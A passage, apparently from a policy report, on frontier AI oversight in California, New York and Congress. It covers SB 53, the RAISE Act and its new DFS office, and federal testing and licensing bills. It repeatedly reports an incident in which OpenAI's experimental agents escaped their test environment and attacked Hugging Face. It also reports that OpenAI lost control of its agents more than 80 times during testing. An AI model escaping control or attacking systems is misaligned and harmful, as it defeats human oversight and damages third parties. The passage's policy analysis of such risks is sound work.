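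Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on September 8, praising it for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" that it thought had spoiled SB 1047. Anthropic and several competitors already published safety plans and detailed reports on their models. Anthropic argued that a legal duty to disclose would stop companies from publishing less as competition increased. This was a sincere argument about safety, but also a commercial one, since the duty would also bind rivals that might otherwise save time or money by disclosing less.

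Anthropic also wrote that regulators "should have the ability to update rules as needed." Three days earlier, the amendments had removed the attorney general's limited power to do so. The company's position had changed somewhat since July 2024, when it wanted GovOps to have the power only to raise SB 1047's thresholds.

### The law's first year

The law does not require OES to publish figures on incidents until January 2027, and its confidentiality rules leave outsiders with little information before then. In late 2026, experts were still debating how the state should implement SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report that Cuéllar co-wrote, argues that California's choices during this stage will affect AI governance in other states and abroad.

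In February 2026, within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group made the first public complaint, claiming that OpenAI had violated the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI said it believed it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The complaint shows that disclosure lets outsiders compare a company's published promises with its conduct, although only the attorney general can act on a breach.

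In July, AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the incident, even though the bill's supporters had worried about this kind of loss of control. Wiener called the omission a mistake.

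The September amendments help explain the gap. They removed financial and property damage, which a cyberattack on a company can easily cause, from the harms that count in a loss of control. Another part of the final definition covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer could dispute either condition. SB 1047's reporting rule for models that acted on their own did not require that anyone be hurt.

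Newsom responded on September 18 by ordering state agencies to develop safety regulations for AI (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Two months later, he announced the next steps on "mandatory safety standards and oversight" (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). California may therefore end up with the binding rules that SB 53 left out. But an agency can generally bind private companies only under powers the Legislature has given it, so the governor would have to rely on laws other than SB 53 or ask for a new one.

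### California's suit against OpenAI

Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. The California Attorney General's Office said in its announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), that it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. Bonta sued on November 16.

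The first page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, and the other law lets public officials act against a public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers or disturbs a whole community. Neither that page nor the introduction, which sets out the state's main accusations, mentions SB 53. The state could still bring SB 53 into the case, because the Unfair Competition Law can also cover violations of other statutes.

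Bonta accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of breaking its internal policies and misleading the public about its safeguards.

Some of these accusations resemble violations of SB 53, but the general laws may be easier to use. SB 53 covers misleading statements about security only if they concern catastrophic risk or the company's safety plan, while the Unfair Competition Law has no such limit. SB 53 provides for fines, but the state also wants a court to order OpenAI to stop its risky activities, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026).

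The case also shows how hard it is for an existing body to find out what happens inside a developer. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the complaint, the company refused to describe all the incidents and answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A regulator with the power to inspect companies might have learned more, and sooner, but the Frontier Model Division would not have had that power either.

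OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the state's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has identified, and that OpenAI would keep sharing information with Bonta's office. Florida's attorney general had brought a similar case in June, alleging that OpenAI released ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe.

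## How New York came to create an AI office in its financial regulator

A new office will administer New York's frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 relied on existing bodies, as California's SB 53 did a few months later. A deal in December 2025 added the office and, at Governor Kathy Hochul's request, weakened most of the bill's other provisions.

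### The bill of June 2025

State Senator Andrew Gounardes of Brooklyn and Assembly member Alex Bores of Manhattan, both Democrats, sponsored the RAISE Act. Both chambers passed it on June 12, 2025, the Senate by 58 votes to 1. In *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025), Gounardes compared the bill's requirements to seatbelts and airbags.

The text that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), borrowed heavily from SB 1047. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. A model counted as a frontier model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. A smaller model also counted if a developer had spent more than $5 million using a frontier model to train it to have similar abilities, a technique called knowledge distillation.

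Before releasing a model, a developer had to write a safety protocol, publish a redacted copy and send that copy to the attorney general and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. Either office could request a version with only the redactions that federal law required. The developer also had to keep records of its safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

The bill went beyond disclosure by banning the release of any model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm," meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could seek penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and could ask a court to order a developer to stop the violation.

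The bill would have given the two state bodies no new staff, money or rulemaking power, and it did not require them to review what developers sent. In a dispute over whether a risk was unreasonable, the attorney general would have had to argue in court without a technical regulator's advice. An earlier version had provided for audit reports, which might have supplied some technical expertise, but the sponsors had dropped them by June.

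### The December negotiations

Hochul took six months to decide on the bill. Venture capital firms and trade groups lobbied against it, as Tech Brew (2025) reported in November. California had meanwhile enacted SB 53, a milder law that opponents could recommend instead. Julie Samuels, president of the trade group Tech:NYC, said a New York law similar to SB 53 would create a national standard, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025).

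Hochul took up this idea. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), her opening proposal replaced the entire text of the RAISE Act with language almost identical to California's SB 53, and she treated it as her best offer. The sponsors saw California's law as a minimum. An anonymous source made the same objection in Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, warning that a law meant as a minimum for AI regulation would become the maximum.

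Hochul and lawmakers reached a deal in the final week before her December 20 deadline. She signed the June bill on December 19, and lawmakers agreed to make her changes the following year, Ha (2025) reported in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*. In March 2026 she signed the amending act, S. 8828, which repealed and replaced the June provisions.

| Feature | Bill passed in June 2025 | Amending act of March 2026 |
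|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Who receives incident reports | Attorney general and the homeland security division | New office in DFS |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | Not banned |
| A model acting on its own | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Generally reportable only if a loss of control causes death or injury |
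| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court orders to stop a violation | Attorney general can seek them | None in the act |
| Power to make rules | None | New office |
| Funding | None | Assessments on large developers |

Legislators won some changes to Hochul's proposal. She had offered California's 15-day deadline for reporting an incident, but they kept 72 hours. The 72 hours also start when a developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred, even if it is not yet certain. In their safety plans, developers must describe "in detail" how they "handle" risks, while California's law refers to how they "approach" them. This last change may not matter much, since the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, describes the two states' required plans as identical.

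The sponsors lost more than they gained. They gave up the ban on unsafe releases and the test based on computing costs. That test would have covered well-funded start-ups with little revenue and Chinese developers that earn less than American ones.

They also accepted California's narrower definition of an incident. Months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and California's law, SB 53, did not cover the attack. New York's June 2025 bill probably would have, because the agents acted on their own in a way that suggested greater danger. Under New York's final act, a developer might not have to report a similar attack in 2027 if nobody was hurt.

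### Who wanted the office

No published account of the talks identifies who first proposed the office. The legislators or their allies probably did, because Hochul's opening offer closely followed a California law that has no such office. Gounardes afterward cited the office as one of the ways New York had gone further than California. The sponsors' announcement, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), listed it first among the protections that California lacked.

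Advocates of AI regulation also valued the office highly. Lobbyists for the Secure AI Project, which backed the bill, wrote in their Monday Morning Memo that the bill's most important achievement was perhaps a "first-of-its-kind regulator of frontier models." However, both the sponsors and the lobbyists had reason to claim credit, and Hochul's memorandum presents the office only as part of the agreement. She soon adopted the office as her own project. In her January 2026 State of the State address, she proposed an Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT, and the state has since used that name for the office that will carry out the RAISE Act.

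Public statements also only partly explain the choice of DFS. State officials said it would build on the department's experience with complex, high-risk industries, according to *What rules has New York placed on AI* (2025), an article on the local news site FingerLakes1. To copy California more closely, New York would have had incident reports sent to the homeland security division, which was already in the June bill. But that division responds to emergencies, while DFS supervises companies continuously and has staff who specialize in cybersecurity and technology regulation.

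DFS's links with other financial regulators may also be useful. Keshav Narayan argues in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) that states could exchange confidential AI safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. The act lets the office pass reports to other government bodies, and the shared reports stay exempt from New York's public records law.

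None of this gives DFS experience in testing AI models. Its examiners know how to check whether a bank manages its risks, which may help them judge a developer's internal controls, but the department will have to hire people who can judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

### What the office can do

The final law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, defines the office in one sentence. The law does not name the office, set qualifications for its head, create a board to supervise it or include conflict-of-interest rules like those in the last version of SB 1047.

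Much of the office's work resembles that of California's Office of Emergency Services. The New York office must set up a system through which developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents, and it must review the developers' reports. Large developers must also send it confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries are due every three months unless the office agrees to another schedule, whereas California allows a different schedule without the state's consent.

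From January 1, 2028, the office must also report each year to the governor and legislative leaders. The report will combine information on incidents without naming the companies and recommend any changes to the law. It must leave out developers' trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety or national security.

The biggest difference from California is that the office can adopt regulations to implement the act and can consider requiring developers to report or publish more information if this would promote safety and transparency. One example in the act is information about the aftermath of an incident. The office could also require developers to send it their safety plans, which they otherwise only have to publish.

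Davis Wright Tremaine calls this rulemaking authority broad, which is fair as a description of the office's power over information. The office might be able to require reports on attacks like the one on Hugging Face. But all the act's examples concern disclosure, and nothing in the text clearly allows the office to decide how safe a model must be. The office also cannot change the computing and revenue thresholds, which the statute fixes. A developer could challenge an ambitious reporting rule by arguing that the power to "consider" new requirements is weaker than the power to impose them.

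### Ownership disclosures and assessments

Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office, which SB 53 does not require. The statement's most detailed requirements concern ownership. A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did so in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners with 50 percent or more, and many such companies have none. A developer that goes public may therefore have to disclose less to the office than before, although securities laws will require it to tell investors a good deal.

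Companies must renew the statement every two years, and sooner if a model changes hands or the information changes significantly. The office decides the statement's form and can require additional information. The public list of companies that have filed must not include details of their contact people, but the act does not expressly protect the names of owners.

The assessments cover everything the state spends on administering the act, including indirect costs. DFS must divide the total "pro rata" among the large developers, but the act does not specify whether that means by revenue, by number of models or in some other way. If oversight cost $5 million a year and five companies paid equal shares, each would owe $1 million, or 0.2 percent of the revenue of a company just above the $500 million threshold. The same $1 million would be negligible for the largest technology companies.

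Funding the office through assessments protects it from some of the budget pressure that SB 1047 faced in California. The act sets no limit on total assessments, so DFS could expand the office as its work grows. But DFS cannot charge assessments until the law takes effect, and the act appropriates no money for the period before then, so the state had to pay for the first hires another way.

### How the office and the attorney general share enforcement

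The office can punish only a narrow set of violations, although the sponsors' announcement said it would "enforce the law." After notice and a hearing, it can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement or to correct false information in one. A company that did not file for a year would owe $365,000 in fines. The office can also collect unpaid assessments.

The attorney general can seek the larger penalties when a large developer does any of the following:

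- fails to publish or send a required document
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own safety plan
- does not report an incident
- breaks its own safety plan

Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the act sets no penalty for those that fail to. Private citizens cannot sue under the act.

The office will usually see a problem first, and the attorney general will have to act on it. The act requires the office only to "consider" sending incident reports and risk summaries to the attorney general. If the two disagreed about how serious a report was, the case might never reach a court. The attorney general does have other sources, such as a portal for whistleblowers in the technology industry.

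Some descriptions of the law still rely on earlier versions or overstate its reach. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that developers would be liable for cyberattacks and other destructive events their systems enable. The final act creates no such liability, although other laws may. In *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025), Mark Berman and Gabriel Oberfield expected enforcement to begin in spring 2026 because the June bill was to take effect 90 days after signing, but the amendments moved the date to 2027.

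### Reactions to the law and the office

No company or trade group appears to have publicly opposed the office itself. On the day Hochul signed the bill, Tech:NYC (2025), which had urged her to follow California, called the alignment of the two states' laws a positive step toward reducing "patchwork policy." Less than a month later, Tech:NYC (2026) praised the proposal for DIGIT as "forward-thinking" and said businesses needed the clear, consistent framework DIGIT would provide.

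The timing may explain some of this. Most of the industry's lobbying came before the office was in the bill, and the public learned of the final terms only when the deal was done. Companies had also won most of what they wanted by then. Berman and Oberfield write that industry leaders had softened the bill's language so that DFS would regulate only more serious conduct. The companies' silence in December is therefore weak evidence that they would accept an office with the powers to enforce the June bill.

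The industry's campaign against Bores also began before the office was part of the bill. In November 2025, a super PAC called Leading the Future chose Bores, who was running for Congress, as its first target. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections, and this one's backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Bores thought the group was also warning Hochul. Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure* quotes him as saying "They want the governor to be intimidated" by the thought that she might be next. Gounardes likewise blamed pressure from large technology companies and venture capitalists for Hochul's attempt to rewrite the bill.

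Bores and Gounardes still treated the signing as a victory. Bores told reporters that they had proved SB 53 was "merely a first step," and the sponsors' announcement said opponents had spent millions trying to kill or weaken the bill.

### Preparing for January 2027

After signing the law, Hochul brought together DFS, the state's technology office and the homeland security division to prepare for it. DIGIT got its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, on September 21, 2026, about three months before the law was due to take effect. Gilman is a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company in California, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. He became deputy director for the RAISE Act. DFS employees were already working on the law, and more full-time staff were to join in the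 following weeks and months, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026).

Gilman's background suits an office that will begin by collecting filings and checking companies' compliance, but DIGIT will also need technical expertise to assess the risk summaries. One possible source is a center for independent testing of frontier systems, which Hochul announced in November. The center will also conduct research and train AI safety experts, Spangler reported in *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (2026).

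DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, and large developers have until January 1 to register, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The office does not appear to have proposed any regulations yet. The reporting duties can start without regulations, but companies will want to know how DFS plans to divide the assessments.

On November 17, Attorney General Letitia James announced a second specialized team, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency (ASSET) Unit. Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in James's Economic Justice Division, will lead it. The unit will take charge of enforcing the RAISE Act and provide technical expertise to other investigators in the attorney general's office, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). It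 will also handle laws on chatbots and AI-generated intimate images, so frontier developers will be only part of its work. Unlike DIGIT, the unit was not created by the RAISE Act, so a later attorney general could close it.

The federal government may try to stop the law. Eight days before Hochul signed the bill, President Trump issued an executive order that created a task force to sue states over AI laws that conflict with federal policy. Berman and Oberfield predicted that New York's law would face challenges "early and often." News reports on the state's preparations in September and November 2026 mentioned federal opposition but no lawsuit against the RAISE Act. A White House official told Newsday in September that a "patchwork of conflicting state laws" would harm innovation and that the most restrictive states should not set national policy. Congress could override the law more reliably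 than an executive order can. James has joined other attorneys general from both parties in opposing federal legislation to restrict state AI rules.

### A proposal to let the office limit computing power

In late October 2026, about two months before the law was due to take effect, its Senate sponsor, Gounardes, and Assembly member Jordan Wright introduced a much stronger bill, the RAISE Act 2.0, citing incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would let DIGIT limit the computing resources that companies use to train models and automate AI research, when necessary to reduce catastrophic risks, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). The attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activities or restrict a model's release in New York, which would restore some of what the sponsors had given up in December 2025.

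The bill would cover developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, including well-funded companies with no public products, which the current revenue test can miss. Developers would have to report every quarter how much of their AI research they had automated. They would also have 72 hours to report a significant increase in a model's risk or in its ability to automate research.

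Developers would also have to let independent, state-licensed examiners assess their safety practices. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that regulators and the public now depend largely on what companies choose to disclose and on employees who may risk their careers by speaking up. He wanted the examiners to have the same technical background as the companies' researchers.

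Deciding when to limit a company's computing power would require far more expertise than processing its registration, and DIGIT was still hiring its first staff when Gounardes and Wright introduced the bill. If legislators do not pass the bill by the end of 2026, when New York's two-year legislative session ends, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January. Hochul has not committed to the proposal. She said in September that she would look for ways to build on the RAISE Act and that the state could investigate safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI systems.

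## A proposed California commission and the federal oversight bills of 2025 and 2026

In December 2025, Alexander Oldham proposed that California voters create an AI regulator with far more power than SB 1047's Frontier Model Division or New York's new office. Oldham withdrew the proposal within three months. In Congress, the main bills of 2025 and 2026 would have given new powers to the Departments of Energy and Commerce instead of creating an independent agency. Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026.

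### The California AI Safety Commission initiative

Oldham's initiative, number 25-0034, would have set up a seven-member commission to regulate "frontier AI companies." These were companies that did substantial AI research in California, exceeded certain limits on valuation, capital raised or spending, and controlled an AI system above a capability threshold. The commission would have defined that threshold and decided each year which companies met the tests. In 2024, an Assembly committee had worried about giving the Frontier Model Division a similar power and put a board above it, but Oldham's commission would have had no such supervisor.

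Each company would have submitted a plan for protecting the public from job losses, safety risks and loss of human control over AI. The commission would have judged the plans against best practices it had identified and issued a certification every year, which it could change or revoke. Companies would also have had to notify the commission before expanding the capabilities of their systems. If a company's plan was inadequate, the commission could have limited the expansion, according to the California Attorney General's official summary, *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026).

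Sources describe this last power differently. Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)* lists "capability licenses" and a power to deny expansions, while the California Legislative Analyst's Office mentions only delays, in limited circumstances. Ballotpedia used the text Oldham filed in December and the Analyst's Office used an amended version, so Oldham may have softened the power when amending it. Even the amended version came close to licensing, because a company could not be sure it could proceed until the commission had reviewed its notice.

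The commission could also have issued emergency orders to prevent an imminent catastrophe, opened investigations and audited companies. For some violations, it could have fined a company up to 20 percent of its California revenue, or $200 million for a company with $1 billion in such revenue. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Executives who knowingly broke the law could have been personally fined up to $1 million per violation, and some willful conduct would have been a felony carrying two to six years in prison. Some private individuals and organizations could also have sued.

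The annual assessments of up to 0.5 percent of California revenue would have cost the same company at most $5 million. In some cases the commission could have based them on research spending in the state instead, so that developers with high spending but low sales would also have paid. If the commission cost $30 million a year, which is within the official estimate of tens of millions, assessments alone could have covered it only if regulated companies had combined California revenue of at least $6 billion. The analysts also noted that companies might move research or investment in response, but did not estimate the potential loss of state tax revenue.

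The attorney general issued the title and summary on February 4, 2026, which let Oldham start collecting the 546,651 valid signatures the initiative needed. The state suggested that campaigns submit their signatures by April 17 to leave time for the usual check of a random sample. Oldham would have needed about 7,700 a day to meet that date. Campaigns on that scale normally pay people to gather signatures, and Oldham had no funded campaign.

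Oldham withdrew the initiative on February 26, according to the state's notice to county election officials, Hackeling's *Withdrawal of 2011, Related to Artificial Intelligence Worker Protection* (2026), which gives no reason. Oldham spoke of pressure from OpenAI, but the lack of money and time would have been enough to stop most initiatives. Nobody voted on the commission, so the withdrawal is little evidence of whether Californians wanted one.

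### The Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on September 29, 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. Their 2023 framework had called for an independent body to license AI models. The new bill instead gave the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing program and left the design of a permanent regulator for later.

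The program would cover any AI system whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, regardless of cost or revenue. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over a system's code, training data and model weights. The department would run classified tests, including attacks by experts as skilled as sophisticated criminals or hostile states, and look for signs that a system might deceive its developers, escape their control or help an enemy build weapons. The department would then give the developer a formal report on the risks.

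A developer that refused to participate could not release its system and would owe at least $1 million for each day of violation. But the bill set no score that a system had to reach, so it would not stop a developer that had cooperated fully from releasing a system, even if the department found severe risks. Mandatory testing of this kind is a weaker power than the licensing the senators had proposed in 2023.

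Within 360 days, the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, based on the program's findings. The plan would recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, along with any necessary changes to federal agencies, such as "a new office within an existing agency, a new agency, or additional funding." The department would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalization.

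Under the bill, the government would collect evidence first and propose a test afterward. This order answers one of the main objections to licensing, that there is no agreed test of whether a model is safe enough. The Department of Energy, one of the Romney group's four options in 2024, was also a reasonable choice for classified work. But the bill authorized no money for the program, and gathering the weights of every leading model in one department would create an attractive target for spies.

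The Secretary could propose a new definition of the systems the program covered, but the change would take effect only if Congress passed a law approving it. If technical progress made smaller systems dangerous, the department could not test them without that approval. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The draft included provisions on frontier models, the workforce, AI literacy and international standards. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* judged the frontier model rules the most important part for many companies.

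Those rules resembled SB 53. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk and face penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that already evaluated frontier models, would do most of the federal work. The draft would give CAISI a firm legal basis, $100 million a year for three years, and permission to pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale.

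In return, Congress would have pre-empted for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. A document from Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could still enforce the standards. Roll Call pointed out that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and pre-empting it.

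Responses to the draft focused mainly on its pre-emption of state laws. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum standard set by states into a federal maximum. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but thought it offered too little to justify overriding state laws. Industry and labor groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

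LawAI, a legal research institute, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but said Congress should not pass it as written. It wanted narrower pre-emption and somewhat stronger federal powers. Few of these critics objected to giving CAISI more authority, and they disagreed mainly about what authority the states should lose in exchange.

### The FRONTIER Act's new office

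Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), on July 23. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said advice from researchers and advocates had improved it since the June draft, according to Obernolte's office. The bill sorts developers into three tiers (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

| Tier | Test | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
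| Frontier developer | Has begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in three years | Publish and follow a safety plan; hire a yearly auditor; register |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in three years | Hire a federally licensed verifier to judge whether its safety measures are good enough |

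The spending tests would cover some companies that California's and New York's laws treat as small because their annual revenue is below $500 million. Under those state laws, a company with billions in investment and almost no sales would avoid the heavier duties.

The bill also covers more incidents than the state laws do. A developer would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model or theft of its weights, even if nobody was hurt. This requirement would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

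A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run most of the system. Within 180 days, the Under Secretary would have to issue binding minimum requirements for developers' safety plans, and could, for example, require every plan to include a particular kind of test. Neither California's law nor New York's clearly gives an agency the power to set such requirements.

The sponsors nevertheless call this authority "narrow" in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), and parts of it are. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. If better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less computing power, the Under Secretary could not bring those models under the law. Anthropic had proposed the same ban on lowering thresholds for California's GovOps in 2024.

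*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates this position in a single line of its definitions. The bill does not authorize a budget or special pay for experts, though the June draft would have given CAISI both. The Under Secretary could charge developers fees, but only to cover the cost of registering them, whereas New York's assessments cover everything the state spends on its law. Congress could still fund the federal office through its yearly budget, but the office would have to compete for that money while writing three sets of rules in six months.

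The Commerce Secretary would choose the Under Secretary without a Senate vote, although the Senate confirms the department's other under secretaries. The LessWrong post suggests that this may be a drafting accident, since the June draft gave similar duties to a CAISI director whom the Secretary would also appoint. H.R. 9925 does not mention CAISI. The post expresses low expectations for CAISI after recent departures of senior staff, but also doubt that starting a new office would work better.

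### Licensed verifiers

The bill would license independent verification organizations (IVOs), which check developers, rather than license models. An IVO would apply to the Under Secretary with a plan explaining how it would test a developer's safety measures and who would do the work. It would also have to prove its independence from the AI industry. The Under Secretary could revoke an IVO's license, for instance if models the IVO had approved turned out to be unsafe and it had not warned about the problem.

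An IVO would have to decide whether a very large developer's precautions made a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk. This is a broader question than whether a company has followed its own plan, which the yearly auditor would check. It is also hard to answer. Two competent IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same model because they would be comparing likely gains, such as faster medical research, with a small chance of an enormous loss.

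The IVO would send a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it planned to fix any problems, and the IVO would have another week to say whether the plan was adequate. The bill sets no express penalty for rejecting an IVO's advice, but the developer would have to publish a redacted copy of the report, and the Under Secretary would see the IVO's opinion of the developer's response.

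Under the accredited-auditor plan that SB 1047 briefly contained, a lack of auditors would have halted new releases. Under the FRONTIER Act, a lack of licensed IVOs would instead mean that the largest developers never had to hire one, because that duty would begin up to a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO with room for a client.

IVOs would also be immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. Victims could sue only over a death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The protection might persuade more organizations to enter a risky business, but their main reason to be careful would then be the threat of losing their license.

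### The Commerce Secretary's power to stop a model

The bill's strongest provision would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk." An IVO that discovered such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary.

The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, usually after warning the developer and giving it a chance to fix the problem. In an emergency the Secretary could skip the warning. The developer would then have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. If both used all their time, the decision would come on day 40. The provisional order would expire on day 45, so the Secretary would have to issue a final order in those last five days to keep the model restricted. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could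 renew it only with a new finding that the danger continued.

No court could review a provisional order before the Secretary issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but would not need that official's agreement. A company might therefore lose the use of its most valuable product for six weeks on the judgment of one political appointee. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to 10 years.

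The bill also tries to limit informal pressure. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through this process, and a company could sue over any attempt to bypass it. This provision responds to events earlier in 2026, when officials used export controls against AI companies without publishing a standard. However, the limit applies only when catastrophic risk is a substantial reason for the restriction, so officials might avoid it by giving a different reason.

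### What the states would lose

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers for outside auditing, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risk. The sponsors' summary names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law as targets. Its preemption is narrower than that of the June draft, which covered any state law specifically about developing models, but it lacks the draft's three-year limit.

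The ban on auditing rules also covers any requirement related to catastrophic risk that makes certification, registration or other approval a condition of developing or releasing a model. This provision would have prevented California from creating a commission like Oldham's. New York's DIGIT would lose most of its present work and would have little use for its power to write new reporting rules.

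State attorneys general could request the federal reports and sue for penalties, though a federal suit over the same violations would take priority. The states would keep part of their enforcement role but could no longer decide what developers had to do. Whether they would benefit from this exchange depends on the new federal office, which the bill does little to establish.

### Other bills in the House

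Like the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9363 would put AI oversight inside an existing department. In June, the House Science Committee (2026) published a text of the bill that would have the Commerce Department establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation within 60 days. If Congress passed both bills as written, the department would have to divide the work between this center and the Under Secretary for AI Security.

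In July, lawmakers from both parties chose the Department of Homeland Security instead. Their bill would let the department order companies to shut down AI systems that it considered capable of "catastrophic harm," according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The lawmakers cited the Hugging Face attack as their reason. The same attack led Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, to propose adding rules to that act on how developers contain their models. He wanted a House committee to start amending the act in September, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026).

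The House sent the FRONTIER Act to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee (LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026)). The two committees could have disagreed about which part of the government should do the work. The Senate sent the Hawley–Blumenthal bill to its own commerce committee. Even members who wanted the government to be able to stop a dangerous model had not agreed on which department should have that power.

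### Khanna's independent agency and the nuclear comparison

By contrast, Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat whose California district includes part of Silicon Valley, called in June 2026 for an independent AI agency modeled on the federal regulators of nuclear power or energy.

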